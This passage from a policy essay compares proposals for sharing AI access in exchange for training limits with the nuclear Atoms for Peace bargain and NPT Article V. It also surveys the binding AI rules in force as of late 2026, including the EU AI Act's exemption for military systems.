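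*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series that Hatz co-wrote, casts doubt on whether AI can support the bargain Eisenhower offered in 1953, in which countries accepted limits on weapons in return for civil nuclear technology. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, so a supplier cannot easily hand over a safe version and withhold a dangerous one. Supervised access partly avoids this problem, because the supplier keeps the model and provides only its answers. But the supplier must then decide which requests are dangerous, and a request to find flaws in a hospital's software could come from the hospital or from an attacker.

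The series suggests "if-then commitments" instead, under which developers agree beforehand on a dangerous capability and may continue until tests reveal it. These commitments would apply regardless of purpose but leave most civil work unrestricted. Their weakness is that tests require a trained model, so the dangerous capability may already exist by the time it is found.

A customer under Article V would have received a canal or a gas well, neither of which could be turned into a bomb. An AI customer could save many of the model's answers and use them to train its own model, so keeping custody of the parameters protects the supplier less than keeping custody of a nuclear device would have. The customer also takes a risk, because the supplier could read its questions, which might include patients' records or government plans, and could cut off the service during a dispute.

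Supervised access has a major advantage over the service promised in 1968 because its product works and people want it. But the gaps in Article V would matter more for a heavily used service. Article V gave suppliers no definite duty, whereas an AI agreement would need to specify which models it covers, how soon foreign users get them and how much computing capacity the supplier must reserve for those users. Governments never concluded the special agreement Article V called for, so countries asked to give up training would be wise to insist on the full terms first.

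A country without reliable electricity or enough trained staff would have limited use for cheap access to a model, just as it would for a cheap explosive without the engineering around it. Safety rules or export controls could also undercut an AI service, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty undercut nuclear excavation, unless someone reconciled them with the service beforehand. An independent body would have to hear complaints from customers whom a supplier had refused.

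Even a generous service would not satisfy every country. Those with the skill to train their own models would probably object to depending on foreigners, as India and Brazil did. They would have more reason to object, because AI matters to many more industries than nuclear explosions did. Countries that could not afford to train such models might welcome the offer.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

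As of autumn 2026, no treaty in force limited the size of a training run or required holders of advanced models to share the benefits. Governments had held talks on AI safety and made voluntary commitments. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They proposed that the two countries begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

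The binding rules were narrower. The AI Act covers the EU market and exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms. Pistillo notes that California requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, but this is only one state's law. The Council of Europe's convention is international but does not cover defence.

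None of these rules limits military training. A European government that used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model solely for its armed forces would not violate the AI Act or the convention, though the laws of war would still apply to how its forces used the model.
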